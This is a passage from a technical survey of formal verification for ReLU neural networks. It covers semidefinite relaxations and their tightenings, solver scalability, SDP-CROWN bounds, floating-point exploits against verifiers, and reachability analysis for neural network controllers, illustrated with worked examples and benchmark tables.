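With one ReLU, the neuron's arrow has to end inside a ball around the target, and an arrow that tilts away from the axis must be noticeably longer to reach the ball. With two ReLUs, the first neuron's arrow only has to reach a hyperboloid, which is flatter near its tip. The arrow can therefore tilt with little extra length, and tilting brings the input arrow closer to x₀. In this example, the two-layer relaxation is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1.

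Zhang also tested a convolutional MNIST network, using hidden-layer values from other test images as targets. The solver found a rank-one solution in 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in 0% for two or more layers.

### Adding the triangle's upper line

For a single neuron, the triangle can be tighter than the semidefinite bound even if the neuron is always inactive. Suppose the neuron's input z lies in [−4, 0]. If z averages −1, the range constraint allows z² to average 4, and the relaxed neuron can then average 0.5, whereas the triangle gives exactly 0. Raghunathan and colleagues' program limits each hidden neuron's output but does not use the lower limit on its pre-activation, so it can fail to account for a neuron being inactive or nearly always active. In a deep network, this excess raises the averages in the next layer, where it can grow again.

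*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) adds the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program. The combined bound is at least as tight as either bound alone. On an MNIST network with two layers of 64 neurons, the original semidefinite program verified fewer images than the triangle program at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, while the combined program never verified fewer images than either.

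The table shows verified accuracy on 100 images for four deeper networks, each named by its number of layers and neurons per layer. The last column gives the better of the previously published results for two linear programs that pass the convex barrier.

| Network | Attack | Triangle program | Semidefinite with upper line | Best stronger linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 91% | 21% | 75% | 44% |
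| 9 × 100 | 86% | 18% | 35% | 38% |
| 6 × 200 | 96% | 30% | 92% | 60% |
| 9 × 200 | 91% | 27% | 42% | 53% |

Adding three layers roughly halves the semidefinite result but barely changes the attack's result, so most of that loss is probably due to looseness in the bound. At nine layers, the stronger linear programs do slightly better than the semidefinite program.

Batten and colleagues compute each neuron's limits by propagating linear expressions instead of using interval arithmetic. With these limits, the triangle program verified 65% of images on the adversarially trained network, where Raghunathan and colleagues had found it verified none. The semidefinite program with the upper line verified 91%.

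The line does not change the bound in the two-neuron example. It allows each neuron's average in the relaxed solution to be as high as 1.5, but the semidefinite constraint already keeps that average to at most 1.207. The line helps when the limits on a neuron are informative, but here the looseness comes from how the two neurons vary together.

### Multiplying constraints

DeepSDP already multiplies pairs of input inequalities. A verifier can also multiply an input inequality by one for a neuron. In the example x₂ ≥ −1 and y₁ ≥ z₁, so

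(1 + x₂)(y₁ − z₁) ≥ 0, and by symmetry (1 − x₂)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0.

In the old solution each product averages −0.29, so both constraints exclude it. Write s and d for the sum and difference of the neurons, as before, and q for the average of x₂². Adding the two constraints and rearranging gives

E(s) ≤ 2E(s − x₁) + E(x₂(d − x₂)) − q.

The ReLU equations still bound the sum of the averages of (s − x₁)² and (d − x₂)² by 1 + q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E(s) is therefore at most √((4 + q)(1 + q)) − q. This bound is largest at q = 1, where it equals √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162, so the two constraints remove more than half of the excess.

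*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) concludes that such products only add computation time, but its proof covers only the squares (y − z)² ≥ 0, which the semidefinite constraint already implies. Products of different constraints can help a great deal. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds them a few at a time and reports that the share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on networks of about 1,000 nodes and from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000.

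### Non-convex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi instead approximate the rank condition itself. It says that no combination φᵀv of the variables has any variance, so E((φᵀv)²) ≤ (E(φᵀv))² for every vector φ. This constraint is not convex. But if the number t = φᵀv lies between ξ and ξ′, then

t² ≤ (ξ + ξ′)t − ξξ′,

which is linear in t and t². The algorithm works in rounds.

1. Solve the semidefinite program and find the directions φ in which the solution varies most.
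2. Cut the range of φᵀv into equal pieces and write down the linear inequality for each piece. Every actual state satisfies at least one of them.
3. Use a linear program to look for a single inequality that holds on all the pieces but fails for the current solution.
4. Add it as a cut and solve again.

In the two-neuron example, splitting the range of x₂ at 0 requires E(x₂²) ≤ E(x₂) on one half and E(x₂²) ≤ −E(x₂) on the other, and the relaxed solution violates both. Without the split, no linear cut on these two averages alone can exclude that solution, because an equal mixture of the allowed inputs x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 has the same averages. A useful linear cut must therefore also involve the neurons.

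The method becomes exact only as the numbers of pieces and rounds grow without limit. Ma and Sojoudi tested it on Iris, a dataset for classifying flowers from four measurements. The original program certified every case on a network with 5 hidden layers and none on networks with 10 or 15. Adding the cuts raised the share certified to 80% at 10 layers, and at 15 layers to 60% with the coarser partition and 100% with the finer one. All these percentages are multiples of 20 and the plots show five flowers per network, so each percentage may come from only five cases. On the 10-layer network, a run took about two and a half minutes per flower, more than half of it spent searching for cuts.

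Total variance was a poor guide to the quality of the bound. On the 10-layer network, the cuts reduced it only from 31.2 to 27.1. A penalty method reduced it further, to 20.4, but did not certify any bound.

In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) argue that Ma and Sojoudi's method scales poorly because it needs one large matrix and many cuts. They add one non-convex constraint per layer and solve a sequence of convex programs, each about the size of Batten and colleagues' program. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than that program does.

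### Splitting inputs and neurons

Splitting the input set reduces the variance. A number that stays in an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so halving the interval quarters the limit. Cutting the square at x₂ = 0 lowers the semidefinite bound from 2.414 to about 2.19 on both halves, while the triangle bound falls from 3 to 2.67.

*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) studies where to cut the input set. For semidefinite relaxations, cutting the set into equal parts along a given direction minimises the worst-case error. For the triangle program, a suitable finite partition removes the error. In the two-neuron example, the four triangles between the diagonals form such a partition, and the network is linear on each. Finding the two-part split that minimises the triangle program's actual error is NP-hard, so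 the paper minimises a worst-case estimate of it. The resulting cut need not be parallel to an axis.

A verifier can also split neurons and use semidefinite bounds inside branch and bound. Proving that the example's output stays below 2.5 took three pieces with triangle bounds, but the semidefinite bound proves it without any split. For a limit of 2.35, one split is enough:

- With the first neuron inactive, the bound is 2.
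- With the first neuron active, its output equals its pre-activation, and the bound is about 2.31.

Triangle bounds still need three pieces. The smaller tree may not save time overall, because solving a semidefinite program for each piece usually takes far longer than computing a linear bound.

### An exact convex formulation

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) gives a convex program with no relaxation error. The program describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, y and y − z, whose product is zero. In the original relaxation, one of these numbers can be negative in some of the mixed states, which let the products in the two-neuron example cancel.

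Allowing only mixtures of vectors with no negative entries tightens the bound. The matrix must then be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of terms vvᵀ over such vectors. Each product y(y − z) is non-negative for every vector in the mixture, so its average can be zero only if every vector satisfies the ReLU equation y(y − z) = 0. For each linear equation aᵀv = b, the program requires both E(aᵀv) = b and E((aᵀv)²) = b², where E is the average over the mixture. The variance of aᵀv is therefore zero, so every vector satisfies the linear equation too. Each inequality becomes an equation with an extra non-negative variable.

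The program is still intractable because optimising over completely positive matrices is hard in general. Brown and colleagues replace complete positivity with a weaker condition, that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices with up to four rows, but not for larger ones. On the two-neuron example, the weaker condition excludes the old solution, in which (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) averages −0.207. The new bound is again √10 − 1, so the many other sign conditions do not tighten it beyond what the two products above already achieve.

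Brown and colleagues tested this relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and it was often exact. Batten and colleagues' program and DeepSDP were sometimes exact, and Raghunathan and colleagues' program never was. All three had median errors orders of magnitude larger than this relaxation's. Removing the sign conditions from this relaxation gave relative errors of at least 243, which makes the bounds useless. These networks are tiny, and the matrix needs rows for both parts of every neuron and for every inequality, so little can be concluded from them about larger ones.

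DeepSDP's pair constraints make only the sum of yᵢ(yⱼ − zⱼ) and yⱼ(yᵢ − zᵢ) non-negative on average. The comparison by Brown and colleagues also mistakenly says that they make each term non-negative on average, so DeepSDP is weaker than they describe.

### Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies

Successively tighter approximations of the completely positive condition form a hierarchy that converges to it. Lasserre's more general hierarchy applies to any problem with polynomial constraints, and *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses it for ReLU networks. At order d, its matrix contains the average of every product of two monomials of degree at most d, so with n variables it has C(n + d, d) rows. Order 1 gives the lifted program.

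A solution to the dual problem proves a limit on the output by writing the limit minus the output as a sum of squares plus further sums of squares multiplied by the constraints. The identity that proved the limit 1 + √2 is an order-1 proof, in which the multipliers are constants. Higher orders allow polynomial multipliers.

Raising the order d never loosens the bound. If the constraints keep every variable within fixed limits, the bounds converge to the true maximum as d grows. This guarantee does not specify which order is enough, and since verification is NP-hard, probably no fixed order is exact on all networks. The table gives the number of rows for three networks, counting inputs and hidden neurons as variables.

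| Network | Variables | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron example | 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Ten inputs, ten neurons | 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 |
| MNIST, 350 neurons | 1,134 | 1,135 | 644,680 | 244 million |

For the MNIST network, storing one order-2 matrix in double precision takes about 1.7 terabytes. This memory requirement is why verifiers rarely go above order 1, or above order 2 on small networks.

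Higher orders become feasible when each constraint involves few variables, because several small matrices can then replace the large one. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022), a book on this approach, reports order-2 bounds for a maximum cut problem with 5,005 nodes in about six minutes. The problem's variables fall into overlapping groups of at most 13, so no matrix needs more than 105 rows. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies the same hierarchy to networks and reports tighter bounds in less time than similar methods, but only on random networks. Fully connected layers benefit much less, since two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons form a group of 200 variables, whose order-2 matrix has 20,301 rows.

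## Making semidefinite bounds cheaper and numerically valid

The semidefinite program couples every neuron with every other, which makes its bounds tight but slow to compute. Its matrix has a row for each input and each neuron, so doubling the network's size roughly quadruples the number of entries.

### Where the cost comes from

Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large linear system at every step. A symmetric matrix with n rows has about n²/2 distinct entries. If the linear system has on the order of n² unknowns, it takes on the order of n⁴ numbers to store and n⁶ operations to solve. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues give these orders in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) and estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Solvers can do better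 when the constraints have a convenient structure, but the work is usually still at least cubic in n.

The semidefinite relaxation of an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons has a matrix with about a million entries. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) describe this as close to the limit of MOSEK, a leading commercial solver. Raghunathan and colleagues handled 500 hidden neurons, but needed 25 minutes per image.

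The amount of computation also loosens the bounds indirectly. The semidefinite program needs limits on every hidden neuron, and finding them by semidefinite programming would require solving two more programs per neuron. As Chiu and colleagues note, this takes too much computation, so verifiers use faster methods that give looser limits, although deep networks need tight ones.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

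A ReLU constraint involves only neighbouring layers, so the program never uses the average product of a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 3. Batten and colleagues therefore replace the large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers. Consecutive matrices share a layer and must contain the same averages and average products for that layer.

Using a separate random state for each pair of adjacent layers does not loosen the bound. Suppose one random state describes layers 1 and 2, another describes layers 2 and 3, and the two agree on layer 2. The program depends only on averages and average products, so we can take both states to be Gaussian, which gives them the same distribution on layer 2. If we draw layer 2 from that distribution, then draw layers 1 and 3 independently, each conditional on layer 2, we get a single random state for all three layers that satisfies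 the original constraints.

The general condition for a lossless split is chordal sparsity. In the program's graph, an edge connects two variables whenever the program uses their product. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more variables has an edge between two variables that aren't neighbors in the cycle. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) treats each layer as one vertex, which turns the network into a chain with no cycles.

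For an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, a single matrix of 2,585 rows becomes one matrix of 985 rows and eight of 401 rows. If the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, it falls by a factor of about 12. Batten and colleagues report a speed-up of about ten over earlier semidefinite methods. They also delete inactive neurons, because the triangle's upper line forces their values to zero.

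Requiring neighbouring matrices to agree adds about 20,000 equations for each shared layer of 200 neurons. Merging several layers into one matrix reduces the number of equations but makes that matrix larger. Requiring agreement only on the averages is faster still, but gives a looser bound, though one at least as tight as the triangle program's. Lan and colleagues also use layer-by-layer matrices.

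*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) splits DeepSDP's matrix inequality in a similar way. DeepSDP can also prove statements that link output and input, such as ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖. Such statements connect the last hidden layer to the inputs and close the chain into a ring, which is not chordal. Xue and colleagues restore chordality by including the last hidden layer in every block. They then split most blocks again to separate that layer from the other two. They could not prove that this second split is lossless, but saw no loss of accuracy in their tests.

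The test networks simulate a cart balancing a pole, and chaining copies of a network predicts several time steps. With three copies, or 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, unsplit DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a server with 692 GB. The doubly split version handled 30 copies, which have 4,800 hidden neurons. A single matrix for that network would have 4,805 rows, but the blocks in the split version have at most 85.

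Sparsity accounts for only part of the speed-up. Rewriting unsplit DeepSDP in its dual form before calling the solver often made it more than ten times as fast. It was then faster than the singly split version in nearly all tests with layers of 40 neurons, and faster than the doubly split version on shallow networks. Splitting by layers also helps little with wide networks, because each block contains two whole layers.

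The lossless result applies to DeepSDP without the constraints that couple neurons in different layers. Xue and colleagues drop these constraints and cite a counterexample to them. However, the constraints are sound in DeepSDP, so a verifier that splits the matrix this way loses the tighter bounds they provide for deep networks.

### When a solver's answer is a proof

Faster solvers often stop before they reach the exact optimum, and whether their answer is still a valid bound depends on what they compute. The lifted program maximizes the output over relaxed states. If a solver stops early, the value it has found (a primal value) may be below the true maximum, so we can't use it as an upper bound unless we know it is optimal. In the two-neuron example, the network's own state at the input (0.5, 0) meets every constraint and has an output of 1, but the network can return 2.

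Dual multipliers can give a valid bound even when they are not optimal. In the S-procedure, t is a valid upper bound if the remainder's matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A numerical solver often misses this condition slightly, but we can correct the bound. Let −δ be the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, and let v be the vector containing 1, the inputs and the neuron values. The remainder is then at least −δ‖v‖², so if ‖v‖² is at most R² for every allowed input, t + δR² is a valid upper bound. Chiu and Zhang state this result for any multipliers with the right signs.

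In the two-neuron example, the multipliers that prove the limit 1 + √2 can be rounded to γ₁ = 0.85, γ₂ = 0.35 and λ = 0.71, with a claimed limit of t = 2.41. The smallest eigenvalue of the remainder is then about −0.0033, so the proof fails without a correction. On the input square, ‖v‖² is at most 7, reached at (1, 1), where v = (1, 1, 1, 2, 0). With δ rounded up to 0.0034, the corrected limit is 2.41 + 7 × 0.0034 ≈ 2.434, which is valid but slightly looser than the optimum of 2.414.

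The correction can be large in a big network. With 10,000 activations scaled to [−1, 1], R² is about 10,000, so even an eigenvalue of −0.0001 raises the limit by 1.

### First-order methods on GPUs

Dathathri and colleagues minimise the corrected limit itself, so every step of their solver gives a valid bound. They scale all activations to [−1, 1] and write the output plus the weighted constraints as c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v, where λ contains the multipliers. They also give each entry of v a multiplier κᵢ ≥ 0 for the constraint vᵢ² ≤ 1. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) is −δ, with δ = 0 when no eigenvalue is negative, the bound is

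c(λ) + ½ Σ(κᵢ + δ).

This holds because adding δ to every κᵢ removes any negative eigenvalues of diag(κ) − M(λ). So vᵀMv is at most Σ(κᵢ + δ)vᵢ², which is at most Σ(κᵢ + δ).

The only remaining constraint is that the multipliers can't be negative, so ordinary gradient steps work. Each step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos method approximates it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The solver never stores the matrix, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

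The Lanczos method can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which would make the correction too small. The final bound therefore uses a full eigenvalue decomposition. On a large convolutional network, the decomposition takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

The table gives verified accuracy on 500 images, for perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Activations | Attack | First-order semidefinite | Linear program |
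|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ε = 0.1 | about 1,000 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.1 | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix, ε = 2/255 | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The largest network has 2 million parameters. An instance took up to 15 minutes on a fully connected network and up to 3 hours on a convolutional one, using a single GPU.

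Raghunathan and colleagues' interior-point solver had certified 82% on the first network. Dathathri and colleagues reached 91% because they took better limits on the hidden neurons from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. With the same limits, their first-order bounds were slightly looser than the interior-point ones. The gap between the certified and attack results is much wider on the largest network, and it grew with network size in preliminary tests. Reducing memory use is therefore not enough to make the method useful on large networks.

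The method also handles quadratic properties directly. Dathathri and colleagues used it to limit the squared error in the output of a decoder, a network that generates an image from a short code. They could certify changes to the code about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

### Low-rank factorisation

Chiu and Zhang search for a relaxed state but write its matrix as UUᵀ, where U has only r columns. Storing U takes about r numbers per neuron instead of one for every pair of neurons. UUᵀ can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that condition.

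In the two-neuron example, the optimal matrix has rank two, so two columns are enough. Written as rows, they are the following.

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| Deviation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average of y₁², for instance, is 1.207² + 0.5² = 1.707, as in the full matrix.

The new problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. But it also returns multipliers, which Chiu and Zhang use to compute the corrected limit. If the correction is still large, they add one column to U, use the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue to improve the relaxed state, and continue the search from there. In their experiments, at most ten columns were enough to reduce the gap to about 10⁻⁸, although the guarantee requires on the order of √n columns. The guarantee also assumes that no pre-activation is exactly zero at the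 solution.

They tested three of Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images were certified for ℓ2 balls, with average seconds per image in brackets.

| Training and radius | Attack | Low-rank with neuron limits | Low-rank | α,β-CROWN | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47) | 757 (28) | 672 (24) | 209 (8) |
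| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56) | 392 (20) | 248 (138) | 11 (11) |
| Against the relaxation, 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98) | 350 (23) | 316 (64) | 23 (20) |
| Normal, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156) | 187 (30) | 124 (253) | 37 (19) |

Limits on the hidden neurons help most on the normally trained network, where they double the number of certified images. The experiments ran on a laptop, which probably disadvantaged α,β-CROWN, since it benefits from a large GPU.

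*(DNN)^2* (2026) applies a rank-2 factorisation to the tighter relaxation that also requires the matrix entries to be nonnegative. The resulting bounds are often exact. But this relaxation can have many valid sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. The method therefore has to search for one that does.

Weakening the condition on the matrix also saves time. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) replaces the single large condition with many small ones on selected combinations of variables. On one network, this certified 52% of inputs in about 19 seconds each. A linear program certified 12%, and the full semidefinite program certified 86% but took five and a half hours per image. Combining methods in stages reached the same 86% in as little as 45 minutes.

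### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) tightens linear bound propagation for inputs in an ℓ2 ball. It uses a formula derived from semidefinite programming, so it needs no semidefinite solver. α-CROWN builds its linear bounds over a box around the ball, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

In the backward pass, each layer needs a linear function gᵀz + h that stays below cᵀmax(0, z), where z contains the pre-activations and c the coefficients. If z lies in a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, the inequality has to hold only on that ball, so SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's slopes g but raises the offset h.

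Chiu and colleagues derive the new offset from the dual of a semidefinite program, but there is a shorter route. For any λ > 0, the quantity (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is at most zero on the ball, so adding it gives a lower bound:

cᵀmax(0, z) − gᵀz ≥ cᵀmax(0, z) − gᵀz + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²).

The right side has a separate term for each neuron, so we can minimise over each zᵢ on its own. On either side of zero the term is a quadratic, and its minimum is λẑᵢ²/2 − φᵢ²/(2λ), with

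φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Adding these minima gives the new offset:

h = −½ · (λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ).

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can adjust it together with the slopes. This adds only one parameter per layer.

If the ball is centred at 0, φ does not depend on λ, and the best choice is λ = ‖φ‖/ρ. The offset becomes

h = −ρ · ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂.

Chiu and colleagues prove that this is the best possible offset for the given slopes. With α-CROWN's slopes, ordinary bound propagation uses the same formula but replaces the ℓ2 norm with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The ℓ1 norm of n numbers is between 1 and √n times their ℓ2 norm, so the new offset is at most √n times as tight. In one passage, Chiu and colleagues write "at least", which is wrong.

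Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with −max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) on the unit disc. Here c = (−1, −1), and over the surrounding square α-CROWN gives g = (−½, −½) and h = −1. Both entries of φ are −½, so the offset rises from −1 to −1/√2. This raises the lower bound on the disc from −1.707 to −1.414, the exact minimum.

The two-neuron network behaves the same way when its inputs lie in the unit disc. Its pre-activations then fill a disc of radius √2, and SDP-CROWN gives f ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact and matches the full semidefinite program, while the triangle relaxation gives 2.414. For the original input square, we can use the surrounding disc of radius √2, which gives f ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.414 and again matches the semidefinite program. For images, the surrounding ball reaches far beyond the faces of the box, so this may improve the bound little. Chiu and colleagues tested the method only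 on ℓ2 balls.

The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images, with average seconds per image in brackets. The Lipschitz column uses the product of the layers' largest singular values to bound how far the output can move, and its times are for computing that product once.

| Network and radius | Attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5) | 1.5% (1.2) | 41% (173) | 29% (0.02) |
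| MNIST, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88) | 0% (66) | 0% (309) | 77% (1) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16) | 0% (8.7) | 3% (290) | 33% (0.3) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10) | 24.5% (5.8) | 35.5% (96) | 36.5% (0.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73) | 2.5% (47) | 6% (286) | 47.5% (1.2) |

The CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, is far too large for a conventional semidefinite solver. On the small MNIST MLP (a fully connected network), Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method certified 53% of the images, nearly all of those that the attack failed to break, but it took 0.3 hours per image. GCP-CROWN also did better than SDP-CROWN on this network.

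Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which favours methods that track Euclidean distances. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, even the crude Lipschitz product certifies 47.5%, only 16 percentage points less than SDP-CROWN. LipSDP could not run on that network. On the smaller CNN-A, it took 1.7 hours and certified 39%, while SDP-CROWN took 12 seconds per image and certified 49%.

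Without this training, SDP-CROWN is much weaker. In their 2026 follow-up, Chiu and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to how SDP-CROWN encloses sets. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. For example, two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 0.9x₂ have nearly equal pre-activations, so they map the unit disc to a thin, tilted ellipse. The axis-aligned ellipse around it is about 38 times as wide in the thin direction. The earlier two-neuron network avoids this loss because its weight vectors are perpendicular.

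The slopes are another source of looseness. SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN, which selects them for a box, and sometimes the offset cannot be improved for those slopes. The affine-image method reduces both sources of looseness by keeping the tilted shape and optimising the slopes.

### Rounding errors as an attack

An eigenvalue correction repairs an inexact solution, but calculating the eigenvalue in floating point also introduces rounding error. Dathathri and colleagues use SciPy, a numerical library, for their final decomposition, so a small rounding error remains in their bounds.

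Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an adversary can exploit floating-point errors. They used MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that would be complete in exact arithmetic. They adjusted an image's brightness to find inputs whose certified margin was barely positive. They then searched the allowed perturbations of these inputs and found images that the network misclassified when run in floating-point arithmetic, although MIPVerify had certified that none existed.

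The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Different implementations of the same convolution round differently, so each one has its own adversarial images. The attack is easier if the adversary can also choose the network's weights, and Jia and Rinard made CROWN produce false certificates this way. This matters if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

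Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting tolerances can't solve the problem. A reliable verifier has to bound the rounding errors in its own calculations and in the network as it runs. Another option is to use a quantised network, which avoids floating-point arithmetic.

Semidefinite methods have the advantage that multipliers are much easier to check than to find. The rounded multipliers for the two-neuron example are short decimals, so exact rational arithmetic can confirm that adding 0.0034 to the diagonal of the remainder's matrix leaves no negative eigenvalue, which proves the limit of 2.434. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, exact arithmetic would probably be too slow, and a checker would have to bound the floating-point error of the eigenvalue calculation instead.

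## Reachable sets over many steps of a control loop

A neural network controller reads the machine's state x at regular intervals, computes a command u = f(x) and holds it until the next reading. Each step's outer bound on the reachable states becomes the next step's input set, so any overestimate carries into the next step and can grow there.

Most machines follow a differential equation, so a verifier must also cover the states between readings. It encloses them in flowpipes, sets that each cover a short time interval. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore compute outer bounds over a limited number of steps.

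### Keeping state and command together

Suppose a system x → x + u has the command u = −x/2 and starts from x in [−1, 1]. The next state is x/2, so the true reachable set halves at every step. A verifier that keeps separate intervals for x and u uses only the fact that u lies in [−½, ½], so its interval for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is ±57.7, while the true set is about ±0.001.

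The same controller written as a ReLU network is u = max(0, −x/2) − max(0, x/2). For x in [−r, r], linear bounds on each ReLU, with slope α for the lower bound, give a next state of at most r(1 − α/2). The other methods also multiply the half-width by a fixed factor, because the network has no biases.

| Method | Factor per step | Half-width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 57.7 |
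| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ (Fast-Lin, zonotopes) | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Bernstein polynomials of degree 2 | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| α-CROWN or semidefinite program | 0.5 (exact) | 0.001 |

If the bound multiplies the set's width by 0.75 at each step when the true factor is 0.5, the computed set is only 1.5 times too wide after one step, but 58 times too wide after ten, because the error compounds.

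The two-neuron example shows the same effect in one step. Bounding x₁ and f(x) separately gave [−3, 1] for the next state x₁ − f(x), whose exact range is [−1, 0]. Bounding x₁ − f(x) directly gives [−2, 0] with α-CROWN, [−1.5, 0.5] with BERN-NN's degree-2 polynomials and [−1.414, 0] with the semidefinite program. α-CROWN's best lower slopes are ½ for the next state but 0 for f alone, so a verifier should optimise the slopes for the next state rather than the command.

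### The wrapping effect

Even a verifier that computes each step exactly can lose precision when it stores the result as a simple shape. Consider a double integrator, a point with position p and velocity v whose command is an acceleration:

p → p + v + u/2 and v → v + u.

With u = −p − 1.5v, the next position is (p + v/2)/2 and the next velocity is −(p + v/2). After one step every state satisfies v = −2p, so after two steps the point is at rest at the origin, wherever it started.

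Suppose p and v both start in [−1, 1]. After one step, the states form a line segment with p between −0.75 and 0.75 and v between −1.5 and 1.5. If the verifier stores the box around this segment, it adds states such as (0.75, 1.5) that never occur. When it applies the next step to this box and encloses the result in a box, it gets the same box again. The computed set never shrinks, although the true set is a single point from the second step onwards. This loss of precision from repeatedly enclosing a tilted set in an upright box is called the wrapping effect.

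The remedy is for the verifier to multiply the matrices first and compute a box only at the end. In this loop, that gives the exact answer because the matrix for one step squares to zero.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model extends this remedy to nonlinear systems. It is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that

g(x₀) lies in p(x₀) + I for every x₀ in a given box.

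Here x₀ is the initial state and g(x₀) is the state some steps later. The polynomial p approximates g, and the remainder bounds the error. Despite the name, p need not come from a Taylor expansion. In the one-dimensional loop, degree-2 Bernstein polynomials give the Taylor model x₀/2 + [−⅛, ⅛] for the state after one step.

Adding two Taylor models adds their polynomials and their remainders. Multiplication takes more work. If B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p, the product of (p, I) and (q, J) is

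polynomial pq − r, remainder I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r),

where r collects the terms of pq above a chosen degree. For example, squaring x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1] on [−1, 1] gives x₀² + [−0.21, 0.21]. Truncation keeps the polynomials small but makes the remainder wider.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this functional approach from methods that compute only the range of the states at each step. Range methods are easier to assemble from existing tools, since one tool can handle the network and another the machine, but they accumulate more error when the dynamics are nonlinear or the initial set is large. Functional methods require more computation because they work with polynomials in many variables.

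### ReachNN: sampling the whole controller

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replace the entire controller with one Bernstein polynomial in the state variables, built from its values on a grid. This works for any mixture of activation functions, because it treats the network as a black box apart from its Lipschitz constant L. If the state has m variables, with xⱼ in [lⱼ, uⱼ] and degree dⱼ in xⱼ, the approximation error is at most

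(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m) · max(uⱼ − lⱼ).

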